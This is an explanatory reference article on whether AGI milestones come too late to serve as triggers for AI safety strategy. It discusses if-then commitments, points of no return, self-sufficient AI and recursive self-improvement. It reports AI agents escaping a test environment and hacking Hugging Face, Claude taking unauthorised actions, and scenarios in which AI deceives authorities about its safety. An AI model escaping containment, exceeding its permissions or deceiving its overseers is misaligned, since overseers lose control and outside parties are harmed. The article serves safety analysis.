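# Do general AGI milestones come too late to guide AI safety strategy?

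## What a trigger is and how early it must come

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do, at least as well as they do it. AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because the systems act against the wishes of the people who run them. Many people in the field expect to need a different plan once AI becomes much more capable. One common approach is to choose a milestone and change course when AI reaches it, and AGI is the best-known milestone.

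A *trigger* is an observable event that people have agreed in advance to treat as the signal to change strategy. An event that alarms people into acting without such an agreement is not a trigger. Whether AGI would make a good trigger depends mostly on timing. If the dangerous changes start well before AI meets a definition of AGI, people who wait for that point will act too late.

### What a change of strategy looks like

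Some safety research takes years to pay off, and someone who comes to expect danger soon has a reason to drop it for work that helps within months. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on how the expected arrival date of advanced AI should affect priorities, says that detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are worth most if little time remains, while outreach to high-school students or support for politicians in junior offices takes a decade or so to pay off. Organisers of student groups have faced the same choice on a smaller scale, and *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* advises them to favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could have an effect within two or three years.

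Anthropic moved people much faster than that in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company shifted around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and that each team had to meet certain security criteria before it could return to its old work. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also tightened security and now cuts off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

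Slowing training is a third kind of change. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of learning from a very large body of data, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay was at least six weeks and that more than 100 additional employees were to join safety projects. A fourth is pushing for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside AI companies, and limit the general pace of development and the use of AI to build more capable AI.

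It is hard to find a trigger here. Anthropic's earlier pause in some of its training was a reaction to unauthorised actions by Claude. The November delay was its leadership's judgement, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. People set triggers so that they don't have to wait for an accident or rely on the judgement of a company's leaders under commercial pressure.

### Why people choose milestones over dates

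Using a year as the trigger instead of a milestone is difficult because forecasts of AI progress differ widely. Forethought's note uses three scenarios for full automation of AI research and development, at the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. A plan to change course at the end of 2032 would come five years after full automation in the earliest scenario and thirteen years before it in the latest.

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published by the Carnegie Endowment think tank, set out the best-known way round this. An if-then commitment has the form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if they are not ready. Two people who disagree about when X will arrive can both sign. The one who expects it soon gets safeguards soon, and the one who thinks it may never come expects to pay for little more than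 some testing. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.)

AI companies took up this form in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model with each one requires. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), speaking as policy director of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, described such policies as conditional red lines that indicate when a company should strengthen its security. The early frameworks varied in firmness. In Karnofsky's 2024 comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic tied particular safeguards to particular capability levels, while Google DeepMind left safeguards to be decided case by case.

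Later proposals use the same idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei has suggested something similar, in which a developer whose model reaches a set capability level would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it.

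Naming the milestone beforehand also makes it easier to see when people later change the standard, though it doesn't stop them from doing so. The 2023 essay *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test of machine intelligence, a program passes it, and people then decide that the test never required intelligence. This happened with chess.

### General and risk-linked milestones

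AI reaches a *general AGI milestone* when it matches humans on most or all tasks, regardless of how risky each task is. An example is AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. AI reaches a *risk-linked milestone* when it gains a single capability that could by itself lead to serious harm or much faster AI progress.

Karnofsky's main example of the second kind is an AI weapons adviser. The milestone is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The person would probably have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent. Once a model can do this, its developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably keep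 a determined user from getting the advice. The developer may also store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six capabilities that could deserve this sort of advance preparation.

A model could pass the weapons test while it was still a poor accountant and an unreliable project manager, because the test does not cover those jobs. A general definition covers them, at least implicitly, so AI could meet it much later. The weapons milestone is also easier to act on, because it is already tied to specific safeguards. Someone who learns that AI has met a general definition still has to work out which danger comes first and what would help against it.

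### The timing condition

How early does a milestone have to come? The condition below is this reference's own framing, which the later sections use to compare milestones. A trigger is in time only if:

milestone date + recognition delay + response time ≤ date the danger begins

The *recognition delay* is the time between AI meeting the milestone and decision-makers accepting that it has. The *response time* is how long a change of strategy takes to reduce risk once someone has decided on it. The danger begins on the date the harmful capability becomes available. That date may fall some time before the point of no return, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's term for the date after which people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer do much about it.

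Suppose the danger begins 24 months from now, the response takes 12 months, and decision-makers need 4 months to accept that AI has met the milestone. For the response to take effect in time, AI must meet the milestone by month 8 (24 − 12 − 4 = 8). If AI met it at month 14, ten months before the danger, decision-makers would accept this at month 18 and the response would take effect at month 30, six months after the danger began.

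The condition is useful even though nobody knows the date on the right-hand side, because the required lead does not depend on that date. In the example, the milestone has to come at least 16 months before the danger, whenever the danger arrives. So the questions to answer are whether the milestone comes first, by how much, and whether that lead is longer than the two delays combined.

Both delays vary a great deal. Recognition can be quick where someone has built a detector. Fortune reported that OpenAI has introduced monitoring tools that should alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and pause the model automatically if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. Judging a capability takes longer. Karnofsky points out that a model may seem to lack a capability until someone prompts it differently, trains it a little further or gives it better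 tools, and that it may seem to have one when it has only memorised similar problems.

Some responses take longer than others, so each has its own deadline for a trigger. A company can presumably change its network settings in days. Building stronger safeguards takes longer, and Anthropic said in 2024 that its security and other safety teams had needed to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next tier of models. Law takes longer still. Karnofsky guessed in September 2024 that regulators might be able to build on tested if-then commitments after two years or so at the earliest, and Amodei wrote in June 2026 of a "slow and rickety" policy apparatus. If new law needs 22 months in the example above, AI would have had to meet the milestone two months ago, so no future event could trigger the law in time.

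Faster AI progress can also shorten the time between a milestone and the danger, while legislatures take as long as ever to act. One way to track the pace is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. It combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score per model. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, this method can detect the kind of rapid acceleration that some researchers expect once AI automates AI research.

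### Firing too late and firing for nothing

A trigger that fires too late fails the condition above, and some milestones are prone to this because of how they are defined. *Toward Better AI Milestones* considers using the displacement of workers in a given job as a sign of AI capability, but acknowledges that for many jobs this sign would lag, because regulation and ordinary friction keep firms from using AI that is already good enough. Safeguards tied to a late trigger arrive after the harm has become possible, and sometimes after it has become irreversible. If a developer published a model's weights and then discovered that the model could give competent advice on weapons, it could not recall the copies. Karnofsky notes that anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

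The opposite failure is a trigger that fires when nothing is wrong. In 1984 a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book by a computer program called Racter. Anyone who had chosen "a computer writes a published work of fiction" as the trigger for changing AI strategy would have had to act that year, because of what the 2023 essay calls little more than a stunt.

False alarms set companies back financially and competitively. OpenAI says that the pause in training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 came at "a real competitive cost". Mathur reports that Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months. Neither company regards its own delay as needless, but a needless delay would do about the same damage. Safety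 researchers who respond to a false alarm lose the long projects they abandon. Forethought argues that some work for a distant future cannot be postponed without loss, though it also thinks that researchers who gather around urgent problems could turn to others if they have more time than they feared. On that account, people can partly recover from a false alarm, but they may not be able to recover from a late one. This is a reason to lean towards early triggers, up to the point where people stop believing them.

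Developers can make that trade deliberately. Their tests are generally easier than the real dangerous task, so a model that fails them is probably some distance from being able to do it. Karnofsky explains that a commitment can use this gap as a buffer by requiring safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it is present. In the timing condition, a buffer moves the milestone date earlier, but developers will sometimes put costly safeguards on a model that did not need them.

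### Where opinions divide

This leads to three views. The first is that general AGI milestones come too late, and people should watch for risk-linked milestones instead. The second is that no capability milestone is worth waiting for, because the effects of AI depend on its *diffusion* (how far it spreads into real use across firms and institutions), which no test of a model can show. The third is also against waiting, but because the slowest responses have to begin now, whatever AI can do today.

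Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about what the general definitions of AGI require, when AI would satisfy them, and whether automated AI research, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers, would come sooner. They also disagree about whether anyone notices when AI crosses a threshold, and whether crossing it changes what anyone does. Another question is how much earlier a warning could come from cyber offence, persuasion, or the drop-in remote worker, an AI system that a firm can hire into a computer-based job as it would a person.

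## The case that general AGI milestones come too late

A milestone helps people reduce AI risk only if they can still affect the outcome when AI reaches it. The case against general AGI milestones is that people working to reduce the risk may have lost most of their influence by the time AI matches humans at most tasks.

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, made this argument in a short post about career planning, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). The usual advice was that anyone who expected powerful AI soon should avoid careers that take many years to have an impact, because AI might have taken over by then. Kokotajlo thought this was nearly right but used the wrong date. People pictured a takeover as AI systems ruling the world and ordering humans about, but the chance to prevent that could vanish much earlier. He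 advised planning around the point of no return, which might come "years before classic milestones".

The classic milestones he had in mind included the deployment of superhuman AGI and a doubling of world economic output within four years. Such a doubling would take growth of about 19 percent a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), compared with today's typical rate of roughly 3 percent.

Kokotajlo credited the same idea to the philosopher Toby Ord, who was discussing existential risks, such as human extinction or an irrevocable collapse of civilisation. Some of these take effect slowly. With climate change, people could lose the ability to prevent a catastrophe long before it happened. Ord therefore recommended paying most attention to the period in which people can still act to prevent the event, not to the date on which it happens.

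The point of no return can't serve as a trigger, because nobody could be sure we had reached it, and by then it would be too late to do much. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* (2023) points out that forecasting it requires forecasting narrower events first. This is a reason to find an earlier event to watch for.

### Kokotajlo's three scenarios

Kokotajlo described three situations in which it is already too late, although AI does not yet rule anyone. Whether a general AGI milestone would have given any warning by then depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, quotes this in a newsletter post alongside Wikipedia's definition, under which AI would "match or surpass human capabilities across virtually all cognitive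 tasks". A stricter milestone, high-level machine intelligence, requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

In Kokotajlo's first scenario, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent (a system that pursues goals on its own) and still has it contained. Nobody knows how to align it (make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend). Competitors are about to build and release their own agents, and there is too little time to persuade them of the danger. Kokotajlo wrote that "even if it takes years to actually conquer the world, it's already game over."

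This scenario gives the weakest support to the claim that general definitions lag behind the danger. A superhuman agent would presumably satisfy Wikipedia's definition while still in containment, and it would satisfy OpenAI's too if "outperform" means being able to outperform. The only milestones it would not yet have reached are those that depend on deployment, economic growth or low cost. But it would meet the general definitions at almost the same time as the danger arrived, leaving no time to respond. People outside the company might not even know that it had met them.

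The second scenario involves much less capable AI. Weak, narrow systems have spread through the economy, and their capabilities are improving much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. Businesses are making so much money from AI that there is too much political opposition to slowing down or to keeping AI out of positions of power. The people worried about AI wish they had done more research, or built a political movement, when the opposition was weaker. At that point, AI would not have met any of the general definitions, since the systems are still narrow. Many narrow systems together might eventually do most paid work, but the opposition would have become too strong before then.

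Some events in 2026 have gone against this prediction. Amodei and OpenAI both called publicly for limits tied to AI capabilities while their companies were among those profiting most from AI. So commercial success does not automatically silence people in the industry who want to slow down, but governments may still not overrule those who want to continue.

In the third scenario, AI is good at persuasion and not much else. Ideological factions with more money and data than the people worried about AI have used it to make public debate so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take AI risk seriously. Alternatively, the people worried about AI have themselves become worse at seeking the truth and choosing useful plans. This is the clearest case of a general milestone coming too late, because AI could do this damage while still far from matching humans at most tasks. The scenario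 depends on AI persuasion being this powerful, which Kokotajlo assumed for the sake of the example.

### Why the dangerous abilities might come first

Two months later, Kokotajlo gave a fuller explanation in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), which criticized the practice of using economic growth to date the arrival of transformative AI. He argued that one set of AI capabilities would speed up the economy after some delay, and another set would bring about the point of no return after a different delay. Anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to show that the capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

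He gave several reasons why political or military power might shift before the economy does. To automate a large share of the world's jobs, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a political faction might gladly pay a million dollars a day for a single brilliant AI strategist. Companies have to design and test products, build factories and compete with established firms before AI raises world output much, whereas a political takeover could be over sooner. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI for themselves, in which case growth statistics would be a poor measure of what AI could do.

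Kokotajlo thought an AI system with bad intentions might not need to conquer anyone. It would be enough to neutralise its opposition, which in 2020 was a small group of researchers and bloggers. If the system's developers had used a defective safety method, it would only have to convince the authorities that the method had worked, and many respected people would probably already be saying so. A company or government that dismissed the risks could achieve the same result by using its own AI tools to win the argument.

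Kokotajlo used European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World economic growth did not pick up noticeably until around 1850. Kokotajlo thought that by 1700 people elsewhere had already lost most of their chance to prevent European domination. He also warned against relying heavily on the analogy. It is limited because European states could expand over centuries and nobody was monitoring world output for warning signs.

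Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was not persuaded and, by Kokotajlo's account, still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He thought companies would develop AI products much faster than they had developed earlier technologies, so they could use each generation to raise output before a substantially better one appeared. Kokotajlo called his own arguments inconclusive and accepted that the point of no return might come years after growth picked up, but he later wrote that the point of no return would probably come first.

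This argument applies only partly to definitions of AGI. Economic growth lags behind AI capabilities because firms take time to adopt new technology, and a definition based on what AI can do in a laboratory avoids that delay. But AI could still acquire dangerous abilities before it acquires the others that a general definition requires.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument against general AGI milestones runs as follows:

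1. AI needs only some human abilities to become seriously dangerous. The section on cyber offence and persuasion examines two candidates.
2. AI can gain those abilities before it gains the rest. The sections on the general definitions and on automated AI research compare the likely dates.
3. People take time to recognise that AI has reached a milestone and to respond. The evidence on this is in the sections on whether anyone notices when AI crosses a threshold and whether crossing it changes what anyone does.
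4. So a milestone that AI reaches only when it has the remaining abilities comes too late.

The first three statements are empirical, and the fourth follows from them. The conclusion can hold even if the dangerous abilities do not come first, because people need time to respond. In the previous section's example, the response took effect 16 months after AI reached the milestone. That is 28 months too late if the dangerous abilities arrive a year before general AGI, and 16 months too late if they arrive at the same time.

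Kokotajlo made a similar point as a dilemma: "Either the strategically relevant AI skills come together, or they don't." If they do, AI could go quickly from being unable to do anything important to being able to do almost everything, and a general milestone would give hardly any notice. If they don't, there is no guarantee about which skills come first. The dangerous ones might well come last, so this half of the dilemma shows only that a general milestone is unreliable, not that it is always late.

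Whether an AGI milestone comes too late also depends on how AGI is defined. If a definition covers every task that humans can do, AI cannot meet it before acquiring the dangerous human abilities, because these are among the tasks. According to the 2023 forum post, high-level machine intelligence "will come after the stuff we should pay attention to". OpenAI's definition is looser, requiring only that AI outperform people at most economically valuable work. In principle, AI could meet this definition before the danger began, because it could do most of that work and still be unable to plan a serious cyberattack.

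Someone could also accept that AI will gain some dangerous abilities early and still think the worst risks begin only when AI is well beyond human level. An older forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson illustrates the possible timing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

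If serious danger began at the 20 percent level, a milestone set at 100 percent would come about three years after it. If the danger began only with significantly superhuman AI, the same milestone would come at most 12 months before it, which is less than the 16 months in the example. A milestone set at half of all work might do better, because AI would pass it during the three years, possibly early enough to leave more than 16 months before AI became superhuman. So a general AGI milestone is most likely to come early enough if it is defined loosely and the danger starts late.

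That case also depends on having a response ready. Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Cotra, describes a plan that several AI companies have adopted to redirect AI labour from improving AI to making it safe during a narrow window when AI is speeding up research. Society would also need some of that labour to defend against biological and cyber attacks and to adapt its political institutions. According to Wiblin, no company has committed to redirecting a specific fraction of its AI labour. Without such commitments, companies would have to wait until after the milestone to decide how much to redirect, under heavy competitive pressure, which would lengthen the response time.

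### Self-sufficient AI

Even a milestone designed around a danger can come too late. Cotra proposed one in January 2026, after a dispute about whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already counted as AGI. She thought it did not, but also that the term had become too vague to argue over. Her alternative is a *self-sufficient AI population*, a group of AI systems that, together with the infrastructure they run on, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

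Such a population of AI systems would need to operate robots that maintained the power supply and replaced worn-out equipment. To grow, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power stations. Over longer periods it would also need to find new energy sources and raw materials, which would require new science.

The milestone also depends on deployment. If AI were capable of running a chip factory but humans still ran all the factories, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate quickly, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. Anyone who expects a longer delay has a substantive disagreement with her about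 the future, and using this milestone makes that disagreement explicit.

Cotra chose self-sufficient AI as a milestone because of its connection to human extinction. AI systems that killed everyone while they still relied on human workers would soon stop functioning, so they would need to be self-sufficient first. But they could take control of the world without killing everyone, and Cotra thinks they might do so while still depending on humans for important physical tasks. She wrote that "we certainly shouldn't wait to implement alignment and control measures" until self-sufficient AI has obviously arrived.

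She was more explicit in a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, published in the magazine Asterisk as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). Cotra called self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and said that one or more weaker versions would probably be more directly relevant to policymaking. She suggested estimating how many humans the current AI population needs to keep going and tracking how that number falls. She guessed that it was tens of millions. Once it fell to thousands or hundreds, she said, AI systems might be able to take over with the help of a small number of coerced or willing people.

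Policymakers could set a trigger anywhere along that decline, which is an advantage over a single end point. Someone would first need to map the whole AI supply chain and work out what humans still do in it, and Cotra said she would like to see that research.

Cotra and Lee disagree widely about dates. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and might arrive within five. Lee thinks it has less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance of never arriving. His median estimate is 50 years, because he expects robots to take a long time to become cheap, reliable and easy to repair. But he thinks AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before it became self-sufficient, by giving instructions to people who wore cameras and earpieces. This would take tens of millions of people, he thinks, and he hopes they would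 refuse. If his forecast is right, someone who waited for self-sufficient AI could still be waiting long after AI was able to make all of a society's high-level decisions.

### If influence fades gradually

The phrase "point of no return" suggests a single date, and critics have objected that there may not be one. Kokotajlo had conceded in his post that influence might drain away over several years and that the process might have begun already. One commenter argued that this gradual loss was closer to the truth and that Kokotajlo had treated it as an afterthought. The commenter added that a point of no return depends on what people are able to do, so one group might lose its chance to reduce AI risk years before another.

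On this view, a pessimist who expects powerful AI soon should think that most of the chances to prevent disaster are already gone. Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss against the influence people have today, so the point of no return comes when most of that influence is gone, however much they lost earlier.

Influence might also recover. *AI timelines and points of no return* (2025) describes a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still turn AI systems off but "there is not enough geopolitical will left to do so". Its author expects this point to come before AI becomes impossible to turn off and to be roughly as hard to reverse. A reader objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence at one moment proves little. The author replied that the term meant a more extreme situation, in which no independent will to govern remained. This clarifies the definition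 but makes the point much harder to identify, because a government that has temporarily lost interest in regulating AI may look the same as one that can no longer regulate it.

If influence fades gradually, a trigger no longer has a single deadline. The response protects whatever influence remains when it takes effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a group's influence is 100 today and falls steadily to zero over 40 months, and that recognition and response take the same 16 months. If AI reaches the milestone in month 8, the response takes effect in month 24, when the group has 40 left. If AI reaches it in month 14, the group has 25 left when the response takes effect, and if AI reaches it in month 24, the group has none.

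In this example, the group loses 2.5 points for each month it waits. A late trigger may still be worth something, so the objection weakens the claim that general AGI milestones are useless. But while influence is falling, an earlier milestone is a better first choice because it protects more of that influence, provided that it is a reliable sign of danger.

How much people lose by waiting depends on how fast their influence falls, which is uncertain. *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023) examines the idea that many of the most important decisions about AI will fall within one short period, when people should switch from building up their position to having a direct effect. The decisions might instead be spread out or come in several bursts, and their importance might decline slowly as humans lose power. If the decline is slow, people lose little by waiting a few months for better evidence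 before they abandon a long project, but they could lose a lot if most of it happens at once.

The important period may also differ between groups. A researcher at an AI company might still be able to change how the company trains a model after it is too late to pass a relevant law. Someone working on that law would need an earlier trigger than the researcher, even if both were worried about the same danger.

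## The case against waiting for any capability milestone

Choosing an earlier trigger helps only if people can use some level of AI capability to decide when to act. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt this is possible because they expect the effects of AI to depend on what people do with it over decades. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has nearly the opposite objection to waiting. He thinks some safety work takes so long that if people waited for a milestone close enough to alarm them, they would have too little time left to do it.

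### Why a declaration of AGI might change nothing

In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *AGI is not a milestone* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. OpenAI had recently released o3, a model that could search the web and run code as part of its reasoning, and some commentators were calling it AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the label, though not crazy, was irrelevant, because a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses, policymakers and safety researchers no reason to do anything differently.

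Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, had a clear milestone because an explosion was unmistakable and the weapon had immediate effects, first on the war and then on world politics. They argued that no particular level of AI capability stands out as the one that matters, and that the world would look much the same the day after AGI arrived.

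They expect no immediate effects because diffusion is slow. Before a new model can change an industry, companies have to turn it into useful products, employers have to train staff and reorganise work around it, and lawmakers have to settle what it may do. With electricity, computers and the internet, this took decades. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 percent, and the period was extraordinary because that growth lasted so long. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the Knight First Amendment Institute published a month earlier, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, which allows for a very large eventual effect.

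Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, offered newer evidence for slow adoption. His team tested AI agents built on models from three leading companies, released over roughly two years. The agents' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He defined reliability as whether an agent gets the same result each time, still works after small changes in its surroundings, detects its own failures, and fails in ways that people can repair. Standard tests give the same score to an agent that always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks and one that fails unpredictably 30 percent of the time. A firm could hand the first agent the tasks it always completes, but could hand the second very little.

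Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In their view, this definition describes the state of the world, so no laboratory test of a model could confirm that it had been met. For instance, AI cannot outperform a medical researcher while people refuse to let it run large experiments on patients, however capable it is. Nobody will know whether AI could do most of the work in the economy until firms have tried it throughout the economy. Anyone using this definition as a trigger would therefore have to wait about as long as AI takes to diffuse.

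That supports the view that general milestones come too late, at least when they are defined by economic performance. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger version of this argument about definitions that require AI to think as humans do. Because AI is already superhuman in some respects and worse than a toddler in others, they expect its transformative effects to arrive well before it resembles a human in every respect. They disagree with Kokotajlo about whether a point of no return exists.

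### Capability and power

The argument against a point of no return relies on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is how well an AI system solves the tasks people set it. Power is its ability to change its environment, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes both capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software, and forms of power, such as ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people.

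If people decide how much power AI has, no level of capability forces them to give up control. They can keep a very capable system as a tool under human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong reasons to do so, as self-driving car companies did, and want regulators to strengthen those reasons where necessary. They therefore reject the idea that AI development has a critical point after which humanity can no longer stay in control.

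This is a good objection to milestones that ignore deployment. Access to a bank's payment system makes a model far more dangerous, and a test of the model alone would miss the difference. But the objection doesn't refute Kokotajlo's scenario, in which weak, narrow systems spread through the economy until too many people profit from them for anyone to slow down. In that scenario, people voluntarily hand over power a little at a time and eventually cannot take it back. The point of no return would then depend on deployment as well as capability, and people could look for it by tracking how much they had delegated to AI.

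The distinction also depends on AI having only the power that people give it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment broke out and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the environment OpenAI designed and the decisions its managers made. That is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since people built the environment badly. Even so, a weaker model would probably have stayed inside it. The better AI becomes at getting around restrictions, the fewer mistakes its developers can safely make, so capability still affects when the danger begins.

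### Their exception, and what changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds a more capable successor, which is then better at building the next one. In 2025 they doubted that this would lead to an explosion of progress, because they expected it to be slowed by the cost of computing power, the need to collect real-world data, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. They added that they could be wrong, and that "it is important to have early warning systems for recursive self-improvement". They said definitions of AGI would not provide this warning, because AI might meet one while still far from improving itself, or start improving itself before it met one.

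*AGI is not a milestone* rejects general milestones but calls for a detector for one risk-linked milestone. It agrees with a central part of the lateness argument, that a dangerous change could begin before AI reaches AGI.

They have since given this exception more weight. In remarks that the technology publisher O'Reilly printed in 2025, Narayanan said that recursive self-improvement, if it happened, would follow the usual pattern of slow diffusion. In his July 2026 keynote he said the normal-technology framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrived, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. He thought companies might achieve it in a laboratory, but he still denied that it would suddenly put people out of work and said he was not very worried about it. That month, in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), he also called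 existential threats from AI a valid worry, though he expected the technology's effects to take decades.

By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The first item on its research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and they want to test claims about such progress to get early warnings. They also write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", although they oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake and think some critics of the AI industry rely too heavily on slowing the technology.

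Narayanan and Kapoor still class *AGI is not a milestone* as foundational in *At a glance*, a list of their main essays that runs to August 2026, so none of this amounts to a retraction. In 2026, they hold that capability milestones give little information about jobs and growth, but that one such milestone might matter a great deal for safety.

They had set deliberate misuse apart in a similar way in May 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson had praised their account of jobs and growth but was not persuaded about the risks. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), another Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that they had never based their view of misuse on slow diffusion. They wrote that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". How much harm attackers can do depends on whether AI helps them more than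 it helps defenders.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think restrictions on AI models can hold back dangerous capabilities for only a few months, because freely downloadable models trail the best ones by about that much. They would rather spend money on resilience. For example, suppliers of synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, and security experts could use AI to look for weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do. These measures help against threats from AI or elsewhere, so they can start before any capability milestone is reached. In practice, these recommendations are close to Byrnes's.

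### AI research does not wait for customers

The diffusion argument is weakest inside the companies that build AI. New technology usually spreads slowly because the people who invent it are not the people who use it, but an AI company does both. Its engineers know how the model works and can try it on their own research the day they finish training it, without having to find a customer or, in most cases, persuade a regulator.

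According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), the leading American companies had already begun automating large parts of their research and engineering. Almost all of this automation happens out of public view, and it is unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that AI progress could speed up by a factor of two to 20. That would leave people much less time to deal with every other risk from AI, even if hospitals and law firms were still adopting the previous year's models. Slow change in the job market is therefore poor evidence that the danger is far off.

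Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that research has bottlenecks of its own. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science for how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If AI can do a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose, for illustration, that AI does half of the research work a hundred times faster. Research as a whole then goes about twice as fast. If AI does 90 percent of the work, the speed-up is about nine times, and at 99 percent it is about 50 times. AI companies could therefore automate most of their research with modest results, then see progress accelerate sharply as they removed the last few bottlenecks, which would leave little time for a warning.

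Narayanan and Kapoor looked for such a bottleneck themselves and reported the results in August 2026 in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Their team gave AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing resources. The researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed what the agents produced and rejected both attempts. Some of the agents' ideas impressed the reviewers, but the agents dropped these after testing them on poor or artificial data. The agents also gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of one budget unspent.

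The test is small, covering two papers. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor call the findings tentative and plan to repeat the exercise with newer models. Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) is similarly sceptical but uses a different method, estimating that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Such evidence gives some reason to think the explosion is not imminent. Anyone running a trigger would collect the same kind of evidence, so on automated research Narayanan and Kapoor are no longer arguing against triggers.

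In his keynote, Narayanan warned that a company could claim recursive self-improvement when its model had merely suggested many small adjustments, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked. Software has done similar things for years. The same claim could also mean that AI had replaced the creativity of the entire worldwide AI research community. People who agree to act "when AI improves itself" would have to say in advance which of these they meant.

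### Work that has to start early

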